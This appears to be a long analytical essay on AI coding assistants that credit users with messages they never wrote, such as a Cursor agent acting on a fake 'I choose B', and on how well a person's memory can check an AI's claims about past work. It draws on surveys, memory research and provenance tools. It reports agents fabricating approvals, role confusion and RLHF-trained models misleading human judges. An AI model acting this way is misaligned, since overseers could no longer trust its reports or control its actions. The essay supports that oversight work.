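### Faulty software or a confused model

A language model receives a conversation as a single stream of text, with labels marking which parts came from the user, the model or a tool. The surrounding software, often called the harness, assembles the stream and adds the labels. An invented message could therefore arise either because the harness labels something as the user's when no user wrote it, or because the model writes a line in the user's voice during its own turn and later reads it as the user's.

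Dwyer first blamed the harness, because the model attributed the message to him so confidently. He became less certain after readers reported similar problems with other products, including ChatGPT's website. Some had noticed that the problem tended to occur when a conversation neared the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. That might mean the model was at fault, but a long conversation also gives a software fault more chances to occur.

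Experiments support the idea that models confuse speakers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify who wrote a text more by its style than by its label. This resembles the source monitoring framework's account of human memory, in which people infer a source from the features of what they remember.

A case from another company's product suggests that both explanations are right. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports that in May 2026 the agent offered options A, B and C. A message in Chinese meaning "I choose B" then appeared, with a date, time and time zone. The user had not sent it, but the agent responded as if they had. Cursor's staff confirmed two faults. Their software sometimes added a message telling the model to continue an interrupted reply, even when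 the reply was complete. The model also sometimes repeated the labels that mark a user's message, so its own text looked like the user's. The staff later said newer versions had made the "continue" messages much less common, but they were still tracking the fake user messages and could give no date for a fix.

That session ran Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in Cursor, so a bug in Claude Code's harness cannot have caused it. But harness faults do occur without any confusion in the model. In *Raw xml pre-filled message after /loop*, Cursor's staff explain that an internal notice the software should have handled in the background appeared in a user's input box. If the user had pressed Enter without looking, the notice would presumably have been sent as their own message.

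Anthropic published an account of Claude Code's recent problems in April 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) summarizes it as describing three faults in the harness and none in the model. One fault, which began on 26 March, repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic, Claude kept working but gradually lost track of its reasons. This fault could hardly explain Dwyer's cases, which happened two months earlier.

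Two later changes to Claude Code relate more directly to the invented messages. In June 2026, Anthropic fixed a labelling error in the harness that had made the software treat messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as keyboard input. Since the fix, such messages "can no longer approve a pending action" in Claude Code's automatic mode. In July, Anthropic changed the notices about background tasks to state explicitly that no human input has occurred. According to the release note, this was meant to prevent the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The July change looks like a precaution against a confused model, since correct labels should already have made the absence of human input clear. It also matches the forum case in which "Yes, please commit" came directly after such a notice.

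A reminder in one type of notice may not prevent fabrications that begin elsewhere. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) cites a bug report in which the model made up a user instruction after some of its tool calls had returned nothing. This is only a lead, because the site's author sells a guide to such failures and has an interest in finding them.

### Why the complaints give no rate

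These reports show that AI systems in more than one product have sometimes credited users with messages they never wrote. They cannot show how often this happens, because the complaints are a selected sample of the affected sessions and nobody has counted the sessions without the error.

Users caught these errors within moments, while the conversation was still on the screen. Often something had also gone visibly wrong, such as an article going online with its typos. Dwyer suspects that people notice only when the assistant "gives itself permission to do something bad". Users may not complain if it gives itself permission to do something harmless, or something they would have allowed anyway.

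Suppose an assistant makes as many false claims about work from the last minute as about work from the last year, and users catch 90% of the first kind but only 10% of the second. Nine out of ten complaints would concern the last minute, and a reader might wrongly conclude that assistants rarely misreport older work. These figures are invented, but the studies of programmers suggest that users are likely to catch a smaller share of false claims about older work.

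False messages can also become harder for a user to recognize over time. The programmer from the first section would object at once if she saw her agent write "yes, turn the check off, it's slowing the build" in her name. If she missed it in March, she might find it in the conversation log in September. The false message in Cursor carried a date and time, so someone who found it months later would have little reason to doubt it. A log made at the time can therefore contain the same error as the assistant's claim.

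Publicity distorts the number of complaints too. Dwyer's follow-up reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News, which prompted other people to describe their own cases. Some complaints could also be mistaken, because a user who has forgotten sending a message might accuse the assistant of inventing it. In some cases, screenshots rule this out by showing that the assistant wrote the message in its own turn. If the screen shows the message as the user's, readers have to rely on the user's word or on the developer.

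When asked, people can point out far more errors in newspaper stories than they complain about. Slate describes a survey by the journalism researcher Scott Maier in which people with first-hand knowledge of an event checked newspaper stories about it. They reported factual errors in 1,220 stories, and the newspapers had published corrections for 23 of them. Some errors went uncorrected because nobody told the newspapers about them, but the newspapers also failed to correct many that people did point out. Estimating the error rate from published corrections would have missed about 98% of the stories that these people considered wrong.

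### Asking the people quoted in newspapers

Researchers have checked newspaper stories for errors by sending them to the people in them since 1936, when Mitchell Charnley clipped 1,000 articles from three local papers. The people he asked found errors in 46% of the stories. Maier's largest survey, published in 2005, used the same method, and *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) repeated it in Europe. In each survey, the researchers sent a copy of every story to one main source, with a questionnaire about errors.

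For the American survey, Maier sent out 4,800 stories from 14 newspapers and got 3,287 back, a response rate of 68%. Sources reported at least one factual error in 48% of the stories and said that 21% misquoted them. Including complaints about judgement, such as emphasis and omissions, raises the share with an error to 61%, according to figures that Jonathan Stray reproduces. Swiss sources reported factual errors in 60% of stories and misquotation in 26.5%.

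People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The American figure is much more reliable than the Italian one, because only 15% of the Italian sources answered. If none of the people who didn't reply would have found a factual error, the American rate would fall from 48% to about 33%, and the Italian rate from 52% to 8%.

The sources had the story in front of them, but to judge a quotation they had to remember what they had told the reporter, unless they had kept a recording or notes. They could check details such as their own name and age without remembering the interview. American sources reported a wrong name in 3.4% of stories, a wrong age in 1.4% and a misquotation in 21%. Reporters may make more mistakes with quotations, which are longer and occur in most stories, but sources are also more likely to be wrong about whether they were misquoted.

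The 21% is the share of stories that sources disputed, which could differ from the share that misquoted them. If 10% of the stories contained a misquotation, and sources caught them all but wrongly disputed 12% of the others, the survey would have produced about 21%. It would also have produced 21% if 35% of the stories contained a misquotation, and sources caught three fifths of them and wrongly disputed none of the rest. In a later survey, the one that Slate describes, Maier assumed that the sources were right.

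Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, asked both sources and reporters about errors in news stories. Sources for 270 stories in two San Jose newspapers said that 47% of the stories contained errors. They listed 200 errors, not counting those in headlines, which reporters don't usually write. Then 47 reporters reviewed the errors listed for their own stories and disputed 78% of them. The reporters accepted 46% of the errors in facts, spellings and numbers, but only 5% of those Tillinghast classed as subjective, which included misquotations.

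Tillinghast compared reporters' opinions with sources' opinions and had no recording to show who was right. The reporters had a reason to deny mistakes. Those aged 36 or older accepted 40% of the alleged errors, against 14% for younger ones, so the result depends partly on who answers. The sources had biases too. Tillinghast's companion article, *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies*, reports that some of them judged even factual matters by "their version of what ought to be". William Blankenburg found in 1970 that sources were less critical when they knew the reporter personally, which has nothing to do with how well they remembered the interview.

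These findings weaken a programmer's "I never said that" as evidence against an assistant's account. She may be remembering what she meant, or what she would say now. People in choice blindness experiments sometimes accepted false answers as their own, but these surveys suggest that people also object to accurate reports of their words. The surveys don't show how often that happens.

One way around this problem is to compare the story with an official record. Porlezza and colleagues describe a 2009 Irish study in which researchers checked the facts in 54 newspaper items themselves and found at least one error in 29 of them (54%). This is close to the rates that sources reported in other countries, which gives mild support to the sources' judgement of facts. However, the sample was small, and two methods can find errors in the same share of stories without agreeing on which stories are wrong.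 Much of what newspapers print also has no official record to check it against, just as a version history does not record the programmer's reasons.

### Journalists checking AI answers against the text

The largest check of AI systems by parties they cite relied on texts rather than memory. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study run with the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Its journalists then rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing and other qualities, and compared any quotations with the sources the assistants had cited.

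The journalists evaluated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%. The most common were sourcing problems, which affected 31% of answers. Some answers made claims that the cited source didn't support, and others gave no source. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot.

These figures date from May and June 2025 and are weak evidence of the error rates of today's models. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since a test six months earlier, although the two rounds used slightly different methods and sometimes different versions of the products. The broadcasters were also judging how competitors for their audience treated their work, and they call for regulators to act in their report. These interests could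 have influenced their ratings of tone or context, but are less likely to have affected their judgments of whether a quotation matched an article.

| Who checked | What they compared the text with | Sample | Share with errors or problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sources in US newspapers (Maier) | Their memory and own knowledge | 3,287 stories | Factual error in 48%, misquotation in 21% |
| Sources in Swiss newspapers (Porlezza and colleagues) | Their memory and own knowledge | 504 stories | Factual error in 60%, misquotation in 26.5% |
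| Sources in San Jose newspapers (Tillinghast) | Their memory and own knowledge | 270 stories | Any error in 47% |
| Journalists at public broadcasters (EBU) | The article or page that the AI cited | 1,053 answers with quotations | Significant problem with a quotation in 12% |

The 21% misquotation rate comes from sources who judged whole stories from memory and could report any misquotation, however small, while the 12% rate covers only the problems that journalists rated as significant. The two rates therefore don't show that AI systems quote people more accurately than reporters do.

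Speakers checking their own quotes from memory would probably have missed some of the errors in the EBU study. Perplexity quoted the head of a British trade union as saying that her members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000. In the BBC article it cited, she said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" of that size. A speaker who remembered only the gist might accept the altered version as her own, since it keeps her meaning. ChatGPT said that Volodymyr Zelensky had called a minerals deal "balanced and fair", but his economy minister had said it. A leader who has defended a deal in many speeches could easily mistake such a phrase for his own.

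The journalists' method has a different weakness, because it tests only whether the assistant's answer matches the article. If the newspaper misquoted the speaker, an assistant that copied the quotation faithfully would pass. Without a recording of the interview, the speaker may be the only person who could object, and she would have to rely on memory.

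## How much a person's confirmation or denial is worth

If the programmer says yes to the assistant's claim about March, a colleague should become more confident that it is true, and if she says no, less confident. The size of the change depends on how often she accepts true claims (her hit rate, h) and false ones (her false-alarm rate, f), and on p, the share of the assistant's claims that are true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines them:

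- a claim she confirms is true with probability ph / (ph + (1 − p)f);
- a claim she denies is true with probability p(1 − h) / (p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

The top of each fraction is the share of claims that are true and get that answer. The bottom adds the share that are false and get the same answer. Doctors use the same calculation to work out how likely a patient is to have a disease after a positive or negative test.

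Nobody has measured h and f for real attribution claims, so the calculations below are illustrations that use rates from other research. A week after the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people said they remembered working on 86.9% of their own items and 39.2% of the foils about familiar problems. Suppose the programmer judges 1,000 of the assistant's claims with the same accuracy.

| | She confirms | She denies | Total |
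| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **90% of claims true** | | | |
| True claims | 782 | 118 | 900 |
| False claims | 39 | 61 | 100 |
| Share that is true | 95% | 66% | 90% |
| **50% of claims true** | | | |
| True claims | 435 | 65 | 500 |
| False claims | 196 | 304 | 500 |
| Share that is true | 69% | 18% | 50% |

With the better assistant, she confirms 39 of the 100 false claims and denies 118 of the 900 true ones. A claim she confirms is true 95% of the time, only a little above the 90% rate before anyone asked her. A claim she denies is still true 66% of the time, so a colleague who treated her denials as final would throw out about two true claims for every false one.

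With the worse assistant, only 18% of the claims she denies are true, although her memory is the same. But 31% of the claims she confirms are now false.

### Why a denial can be strong evidence and still be wrong

Confirmations and denials are easier to compare using odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. With the borrowed rates, a confirmation multiplies the odds by h/f, about 2.2, and a denial divides them by (1 − f)/(1 − h), about 4.6. Her denial is therefore stronger evidence than her confirmation, however accurate the assistant is. But if 90% of the assistant's claims are true, the odds start at 9 to 1, and a denial lowers them to nearly 2 to 1 in favour of the claim. A denied claim is more likely false than true only if fewer than about 82% of the assistant's claims are true.

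The value of p can differ between parts of the same sentence. An assistant that reads the version history might be right 99% of the time about who made a change and 60% of the time about why. With the same h and f, the programmer's denial would leave a 96% chance that she made the change, but only a 24% chance that the stated reason is right. If she says no to the whole sentence about March, her colleague can't tell which part she is rejecting.

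Keeping h and f fixed while changing p is a simplification. A medical test developed where a disease is common typically detects a smaller share of cases and gives fewer false alarms where the disease is rare (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*). People's judgements change in the same direction. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In Zindulka's experiment, only 40 of the 60 items were the participant's own. A programmer whose assistant is right 90% of the time would probably say yes more readily than those participants, so more than 39 of the 100 false claims might pass.

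### "That idea was yours"

The programmer's confirmation is weaker evidence when the claim is about who had an idea. Suppose she wrote a sentence herself and the assistant says the idea behind it was also hers. In Zindulka's experiment, people who recognised a sentence they had written called the idea their own 92.4% of the time when it was, and 62.3% when it had come from the chatbot. If half of such claims are true, her confirmation raises the probability that the claim is true only from 50% to about 60%.

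Her answer means something different if the chatbot wrote the sentence, because people then tended to credit it with the idea as well.

| Who wrote the sentence | Calls the idea own, if true | Calls the idea own, if false | True after a yes | True after a no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person | 92.4% | 62.3% | 60% | 17% |
| The chatbot | 64.0% | 20.7% | 76% | 31% |

The last two columns assume that half the claims are true. A yes is worth more when the chatbot wrote the sentence, and a no is worth more when the person did. In both cases, the more informative answer goes against what people would guess from the sentence.

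The same figures apply if the assistant says "I suggested this" about a sentence she wrote. People credited the chatbot with 37.7% of the ideas it had supplied and 7.6% of their own, so if half of such claims are true, her agreement raises the probability that this one is true from 50% to 83%. A colleague can rely on her much more when she agrees that the idea was the assistant's than when she agrees that it was her own.

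### Errors that the assistant and the person share

Zindulka and colleagues wrote their foils to be distinctive, whereas an assistant's false claims are likely to be things the person could easily have done. So f in Bayes' rule has to be the share of the assistant's own false claims that she accepts. Roediger and McDermott's first word-list experiment shows how much this can matter. Students accepted 86% of the words they had heard and 84% of the missing words, and at those rates a confirmation would raise a probability of 50% to just 51%.

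Engineers have the same problem when one fallible system checks another. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for software in which AI models both write and test the code. For attribution claims, let b be the probability that the assistant makes a false claim in a given situation, and t the probability that the person would accept it. Across all situations, the share of claims that are false *and* accepted is

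average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive if the assistant tends to be wrong in the same situations where the person tends to accept false claims. Leaving out the covariance means assuming the two kinds of failure are uncorrelated.

In an invented example, an assistant makes 1,000 claims about a programmer's work, half about acts typical of her and half about untypical ones. It is wrong about 18% of the typical acts (90 claims), and she accepts 65% of those false claims. It is wrong about 2% of the untypical acts (10 claims), and she accepts 13% of those. A researcher who tested her with equal numbers of typical and untypical false claims would find that she accepts 39%, and would expect her to accept 39 of the assistant's 100 false claims. She accepts about 60, because 90 of the 100 concern typical acts.

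Ghanem proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and in this example the ratio is about 1.5. If half of the assistant's claims were false and the programmer accepted 60% of the false ones, 59% of the claims she confirmed would be true, instead of 69%.

No one has measured this ratio for attribution claims, but other evidence suggests that it is above 1. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites breast-screening research which found that tumours that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model had got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. These studies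 tested judgement and knowledge, but a person may know things about her own past that no model could infer.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, describe an error much closer to "you approved this". They built conversations in which an assistant proposed a standing arrangement, such as declining all future sales pitches, and the user either accepted it or moved on without responding. They examined what two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had stored. When the agents stored an ignored proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

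If such an agent later says "you asked me to decline these", the claim may seem familiar because the user has probably read the proposal. People should therefore find it harder to reject than the foils in Zindulka's study, which participants had never seen, though Chen and colleagues tested only the agents. They also found that users in real chatbot conversations accepted 41.3% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly, so even a user with perfect memory might be unable to say whether they had approved something.

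Training may make the problem worse. Many chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which may remove the errors people notice and leave the ones they miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that RLHF raised people's error rate in judging a model's answers to questions from 42.9% to 58.5%, or from 40.8% to 48.2% with a more general form of training. Those models are now old, and the study didn't test claims about the judges' own past.

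### What the assistant's suggestion adds

Zindulka's participants answered a neutral question, but the programmer hears the assistant's answer first. *Ignoring Memory Hints* (Selmeczy and Dobbins, 2017) measured how such a hint affects both h and f. Thirty students studied words and then took recognition tests. Before most test words they saw the hint "likely old" or "likely new", and they knew the hints were right 75% of the time.

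| Condition | Old words accepted | New words accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hint | 76% | 26% |
| "Likely old", told to use hints | 87% | 43% |
| No hint, in tests where they should ignore hints | 72% | 23% |
| "Likely old", told to ignore hints | 80% | 35% |

The hint raised false alarms (calling a new word old) by 17 points and hits by 11. It barely changed the students' ability to tell old words from new (d′ was 1.48 without a hint and 1.40 with one), so it mainly made them more willing to call a word old. Telling them to ignore the hint reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In a second experiment, the hint still influenced students when it appeared after the word, sometimes so late that most would normally have answered already. In a third, offering money for ignoring the hints also helped only partly.

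Shifting the borrowed rates by the same amount on the scale used for d′ gives a hit rate of about 94% and a false-alarm rate of about 58%. A confirmation then multiplies the odds by 1.6 instead of 2.2, while a denial divides them by nearly 7 instead of 4.6. The programmer's answer therefore deserves more weight than the same answer given unprompted if she contradicts the assistant, and less if she agrees.

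Her agreement is worth less because it partly repeats what the assistant said, and the colleague has already accounted for the assistant's reliability in p. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the general mistake as treating agreement between a person and an AI as "independent corroboration". Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, calculate how much weight each party's evidence should get when they share some of it. If the two are equally well informed and the person already has a share λ of the AI's evidence, the right weight for each is 1/(1 + λ).

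Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and the assistant's evidence and the programmer's each favour it by 4 to 1 on their own. If none of the evidence is shared, the combined odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If half of it is shared, they are about 6 to 1, or 86%. If the programmer remembers the reason for the March edit only because she read the assistant's summary on Monday, all of the evidence is shared, and the odds remain 4 to 1, or 80%.

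Kong and colleagues show that a person who ignores a large overlap can become less accurate as the AI gets better. Distrusting the AI can partly make up for this mistake. When they applied their model to 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with an AI's help, they estimated that people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. People may treat a claim about their own past differently from an exam question.

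### Credit and blame

A person may also have a reason to prefer one answer. A programmer who wants credit for a good idea will be more likely to say yes, which raises both h and f, much as a hint does. Fear of blame for the missing check would lower both. If this fear were as strong as the hint but worked in the opposite direction, she would accept about 76% of true claims and 23% of false ones. Her confirmation would then multiply the odds by 3.3, and her denial would divide them by only 3.2. An answer against her interest is therefore better evidence than one that serves it.

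Even when a person is honest, the consequences of an answer can influence how much evidence they want before they say yes. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, studied this with old and new items that people could hardly tell apart. In one scenario, participants acted as a security patrol and had to avoid either letting dangerous people go or harming innocent ones. They often made the error they were supposed to avoid, about as often when money was at stake. This suggests that honest people adjust their answers less than the stakes would justify. It is little evidence about someone who remembers perfectly well and denies it anyway.

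### Hesitant answers

A colleague who accepts only yes or no as an answer loses information. Bayes' rule works for any answer, including "I think so", if one knows how often people give that answer when a claim is true and how often they give it when the claim is false.

In Roediger and McDermott's first word-list experiment, students gave a hesitant yes to 11% of the words on the lists and 26% of the missing words. At those rates, if half of an AI's claims were true, a hesitant yes would lower the probability that a given claim was true from 50% to 30%. The lists came from a set chosen to cause errors, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere, but "I think so" shouldn't automatically count as weak support.

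Eyewitness research also supports treating hesitant answers separately from confident ones. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that witnesses who are unsure when they first identify a suspect are often wrong, while those who are sure are surprisingly accurate if the police test them properly. Confidence was much less useful in Zindulka's experiment, particularly for judging who had thought of an idea when people had used AI for only one of the two steps.

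Suggestion also affects confidence. Selmeczy and Dobbins asked students to rate their confidence from 50 (guessing) to 100 (certain). When students correctly called a word new, their confidence averaged 80 without a hint and 77 after the hint "likely old". Someone who rightly contradicts an assistant may therefore sound less sure than they would have without a suggestion, and a colleague who dismisses hesitant denials would dismiss some correct ones.

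"I don't remember doing that" is also different from "I didn't do that". Zindulka's participants could only say whether they remembered working on an item, so the 118 denials of true claims in the first table are cases of forgetting. If the programmer says no because she was on leave in March, her answer is much stronger evidence than those denials, provided she is right about her leave.

### When an imperfect witness is still the best available

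The programmer may still know more about her own work than anyone else, even if her memory is imperfect. Courts hear eyewitnesses even though some of them are wrong. Her answer carries some information to the extent that h is greater than f for the kind of claim in question, but it is useful only if it can also change what her colleague does.

With the borrowed rates and an assistant that is right 90% of the time, a claim is 95% likely to be true if she says yes and 66% likely if she says no. A colleague who would act on any claim more likely true than false would act either way, so he has no reason to ask her. If he wants to be 80% sure before turning the check back on, he would do it only after a yes, and if he needs to be 99% sure, even a yes isn't enough.

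Whether the colleague should rely on her answers depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Following her answers would produce 157 errors in the 1,000 claims (39 false ones accepted and 118 true ones rejected), compared with 100 if he believed every claim. If all errors are equally harmful, he would do better not to ask her. But if accepting a false claim does four times as much harm as rejecting a true one, believing every claim does 400 units of harm and following her answers does about 275. She is worth asking once a false acceptance is about twice as harmful as a false rejection. With the assistant that is right half the time, following her answers reduces the errors from 500 to 261, so she is worth asking even if both mistakes are equally harmful.

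The version history is a better source than she is for the date of a change and the account that made it, but she may be the only source for a reason nobody wrote down. In that case her colleague should ask her, and should treat her answer as changing the odds by a factor of perhaps two, or less if the assistant has already told her what to remember.

Asking more people helps only if each of them is more likely to reject a false claim than to accept it. Suppose an assistant told a team of three that the idea for a feature was theirs, when the assistant had suggested it and the team had written it up. If each person independently accepted such a claim 62% of the time, a majority would accept it 68% of the time. Likewise, in the study of annotators, combining more judgements reduced errors in almost every condition except those in which individuals were wrong more than half the time.

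## Ways of checking that depend less on memory

A colleague can't improve the programmer's memory of March, but he can change what he asks her and when, measure how readily she accepts false claims, and use records or other people to answer parts of the question.

### Asking before she sees the claim

Her colleague could ask the programmer, "What did you change in the build settings this spring?" and write down her reply before she reads the assistant's sentence, so that the sentence can't influence her answer. In the word-list experiments, people made far fewer errors in the words they volunteered than in the words they accepted when shown them. *Telling a good story* (LaPaglia and Chan, 2019) provides comparable figures for memory of an event.

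In each of three experiments, 120 students watched a 25-minute television episode about a bank robbery. Half then answered 14 open questions about it, such as how many warning shots the robber fired, while the others played Tetris. The researchers later gave all the students false versions of seven of these details, such as that he fired two shots when he had fired three, followed by a final test. Only 2–5% of the answers to the first questions happened to match a false version. On the final test, the students who had answered those questions reported 19–53% of the false details, depending on how the researchers had presented them.

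Asking early has drawbacks. The students got only 57–59% of the first answers right, so the programmer may well leave out an edit she made. Recalling an event can also make people easier to mislead afterwards. The table gives the share of false details that students reported on the final test in the first two experiments.

| How students met the false details | Answered questions first | Played Tetris first |
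| --- | --- | --- |
| In a full story of the robbery | 53% | 36% |
| In the same story without most of its context | 36% | 37% |
| In questions placed within the story | 36% | 24% |
| In questions alone | 19% | 32% |

LaPaglia and Chan think the first questions drew students' attention to certain details, so they learned the false versions better when a story later supplied them. Without the story, students were more likely to compare each detail with what they had seen. An assistant's claim often comes with a story, such as a slow build that led to a decision in March, so it probably resembles the cases where early recall did harm.

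*Retrieval Enhances Eyewitness Suggestibility to Misinformation in Free and Cued Recall* (Wilford, Chan and Tuhn, 2014) also found the harm with free recall, so it isn't limited to specific questions. But *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 432 studies, found that testing people beforehand made no significant difference overall. Any harm is to later answers, so the colleague can avoid most of it by relying on the answer he wrote down first, whatever she says after reading the assistant's account.

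If an AI assistant addresses a user directly, it is difficult to get her own account of her work first, because she sees the assistant's claim before anyone can ask her. The assistant could ask for her account before giving its own, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Asking where the memory comes from

The form of the question still matters once the programmer has read the claim. *And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993) describes two experiments in which Lindsay and Johnson tested this in 1989. Participants looked at a picture and then read a text about it. Half of them read an accurate text, and the other half read one that mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. In a surprise test, some participants answered yes or no to whether each object had been in the picture. Others said whether it had appeared in the picture, the text, both or neither.

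When people answered yes or no, those who had read the misleading text were more likely to say that objects it mentioned had been in the picture. The text had no such effect on people who chose a source. The source monitoring framework explains this by suggesting that an object someone has read about is familiar, which can be enough for a "yes", but a list of sources makes them consider whether they only read about it.

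The first experiment left two other explanations open. People taking the yes/no test might have said yes to objects they knew came from the text, and the instructions for the source test might have warned people that some objects were only in the text. In the second experiment, Lindsay and Johnson asked people whether they remembered *seeing* each object, removed the possible warning, and got the same result.

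These tests were given without a long delay, so Nuest repeated the second experiment with a one-week interval. Source questions still prevented the effect. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same pattern among 128 older adults.

But source questions don't always work. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, note that in several other studies people often credited a suggested detail to the original event even on a source test. *False recognition occurs more frequently during source identification than during old-new recognition* (2001) reports three word-list experiments in which people accepted more words that weren't on the list when they had to say where each word came from.

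One possible reason for the conflict is that the misleading objects had a real source, the text, which participants could choose. A missing word had none, and a choice of sources may have suggested that it must have come from somewhere. If so, a source question should help the programmer when she has read the false claim before, perhaps in Monday's summary, but could mislead her when she hasn't. The colleague can reduce this risk by offering answers that don't assume a memory:

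- "I remember doing it."
- "I remember reading it or hearing it from someone."
- "I don't remember it, but it sounds like something I would do."
- "I don't know."

Giving people permission to say "I don't know" may not be enough. LaPaglia and Chan told their students not to guess, but in the first experiment 37% of the early answers were wrong and only 5% were blank or "I don't know". The programmer is more likely to choose "I don't know" if it appears next to the other options and nobody treats it as an evasion. However, some people will choose it when they could have answered correctly.

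Zindulka and colleagues asked people who had worked with AI a week earlier where ideas and sentences had come from, and the answers were often wrong. The study didn't compare source questions with yes-or-no questions, and participants who recognised an item couldn't answer "I don't know" about its source. So it is unclear how much asking about sources or allowing "I don't know" would help people check AI claims about their own work.

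### Testing her with false claims

None of these questions measures how often the programmer accepts false claims. To measure that, the colleague could mix foils into a list of true claims about her work. If she accepts four of 20 foils, her measured false-alarm rate is 20%, but her true rate could be quite different.

The usual 95% interval here runs from roughly 6% to 44%. The lower end is the rate that would give her a 2.5% chance of accepting four or more of the 20 foils, and the upper end is the rate that would give her a 2.5% chance of accepting four or fewer.

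That interval is too wide to be much use. If she accepts 87% of true claims and half of the assistant's claims are true, a claim she confirms is 94% likely to be true at the lower end of the interval and 66% at the upper end. Even if she rejected all 20 foils, her actual rate of accepting foils could be as high as 17%. If she accepted 40 of 200 foils, the interval would narrow to about 15–26%, but few people would sit through a test that long. Ten programmers could judge 20 foils each, which would give a better estimate of the group's average but would still leave each person's own rate uncertain.

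Foils also have to resemble the assistant's real mistakes, or the measured rate will be too low. The best foils may be claims the assistant has already made that somebody has disproved from a record. If the programmer knows that the list contains foils, she will probably check it more carefully than she usually checks the assistant's claims.

Foils can themselves create false beliefs. Nuest describes a 1975 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus in which people watched a film of a car accident. Loftus then asked some of them whether they had seen a barn, which the film didn't show. A week later, these people were more likely than the others to say they had seen one.

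A 2022 study by Otgaar and colleagues, described in *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), used a procedure even closer to a list of foils. Participants marked which events on a list had happened to them. The researchers took people who said they had never lost their swimming trunks and added that event to a second list of things they had supposedly experienced. Between 9% and 30% of them then falsely remembered losing their trunks. A foil among the programmer's true claims would likewise appear in a list that she has good reason to trust.

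The obvious precaution is to tell the person afterwards which claims were false. Blank and Launay combined 25 studies in which researchers warned people about misinformation just before testing their memory. On average, the warnings cut the effect of the misinformation by more than half and barely harmed memory for details that had not been falsified. They seemed to work best when the researchers also explained why they had misled people, although only three studies did this. Loftus and colleagues add that naming the false details works much better than a general warning, and that a warning can fail if people have encountered the false detail more than once.

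These results suggest using each foil only once, then identifying it and explaining its purpose right after the test. Blank and Launay included only warnings given immediately before a memory test, so the results don't show that an explanation in March would still protect her in September. The colleague should also keep the foils out of any conversation that an assistant can save to its memory, because the assistant might repeat one months later as a fact about her. Invented approvals of something serious are poor foils because she could end up blaming herself for them.

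### Records made at the time

A record made at the time may settle a question that memory can't. Zindulka and colleagues point out that when two people write together, each may keep notes or remember their own part. Someone working with an AI system has no such partner, so they depend more on what the software saves.

Some writing tools save this information during writing. HaLLMark, a research system that Zindulka and colleagues describe, keeps a history of a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. Another system, IdeationWeb, shows human and AI ideas in different colours in a diagram. With a history like HaLLMark's, a writer could look up whether a sentence came from the AI instead of guessing from its style.

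A programmer's version history usually shows only which account saved a change. Some research tools have tried to identify AI-written code by the size of an insertion, but this could confuse an AI's work with text that a person pasted in. *FlightRecorder* (Dick, Bliem and colleagues, 2026) presents a more direct method, an extension for the code editor VSCode that reads GitHub Copilot's activity log. The extension distinguishes edits by Copilot's agent from completions that the programmer accepted while typing. After each such event or burst of events, it saves a snapshot of the files with the time and type of event. It also saves the chat and can show which snapshot introduced each character of the code.

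Dick and colleagues tried it with 18 computer science students, who worked for an hour alone or in pairs, and collected valid data from 16. The agent wrote nearly all of the pairs' code. An ordinary version history could have credited all that code to the student whose account saved it.

The tool has gaps that matter for attribution claims:

- It saves an agent's edit before the programmer has reviewed it, and cannot record whether she accepted it. A rejection may be visible only because the edit is missing from a later snapshot.
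- It doesn't yet save human edits separately, so a snapshot taken after an agent's edit may also contain lines that the programmer typed.
- It doesn't link an edit directly to the prompt behind it, though each snapshot of an agent's edit includes a request number that researchers can use to find the prompt.
- It doesn't yet record the commands that an agent runs in a terminal. For one group, the agent worked that way for about half an hour and left a hole in the data.

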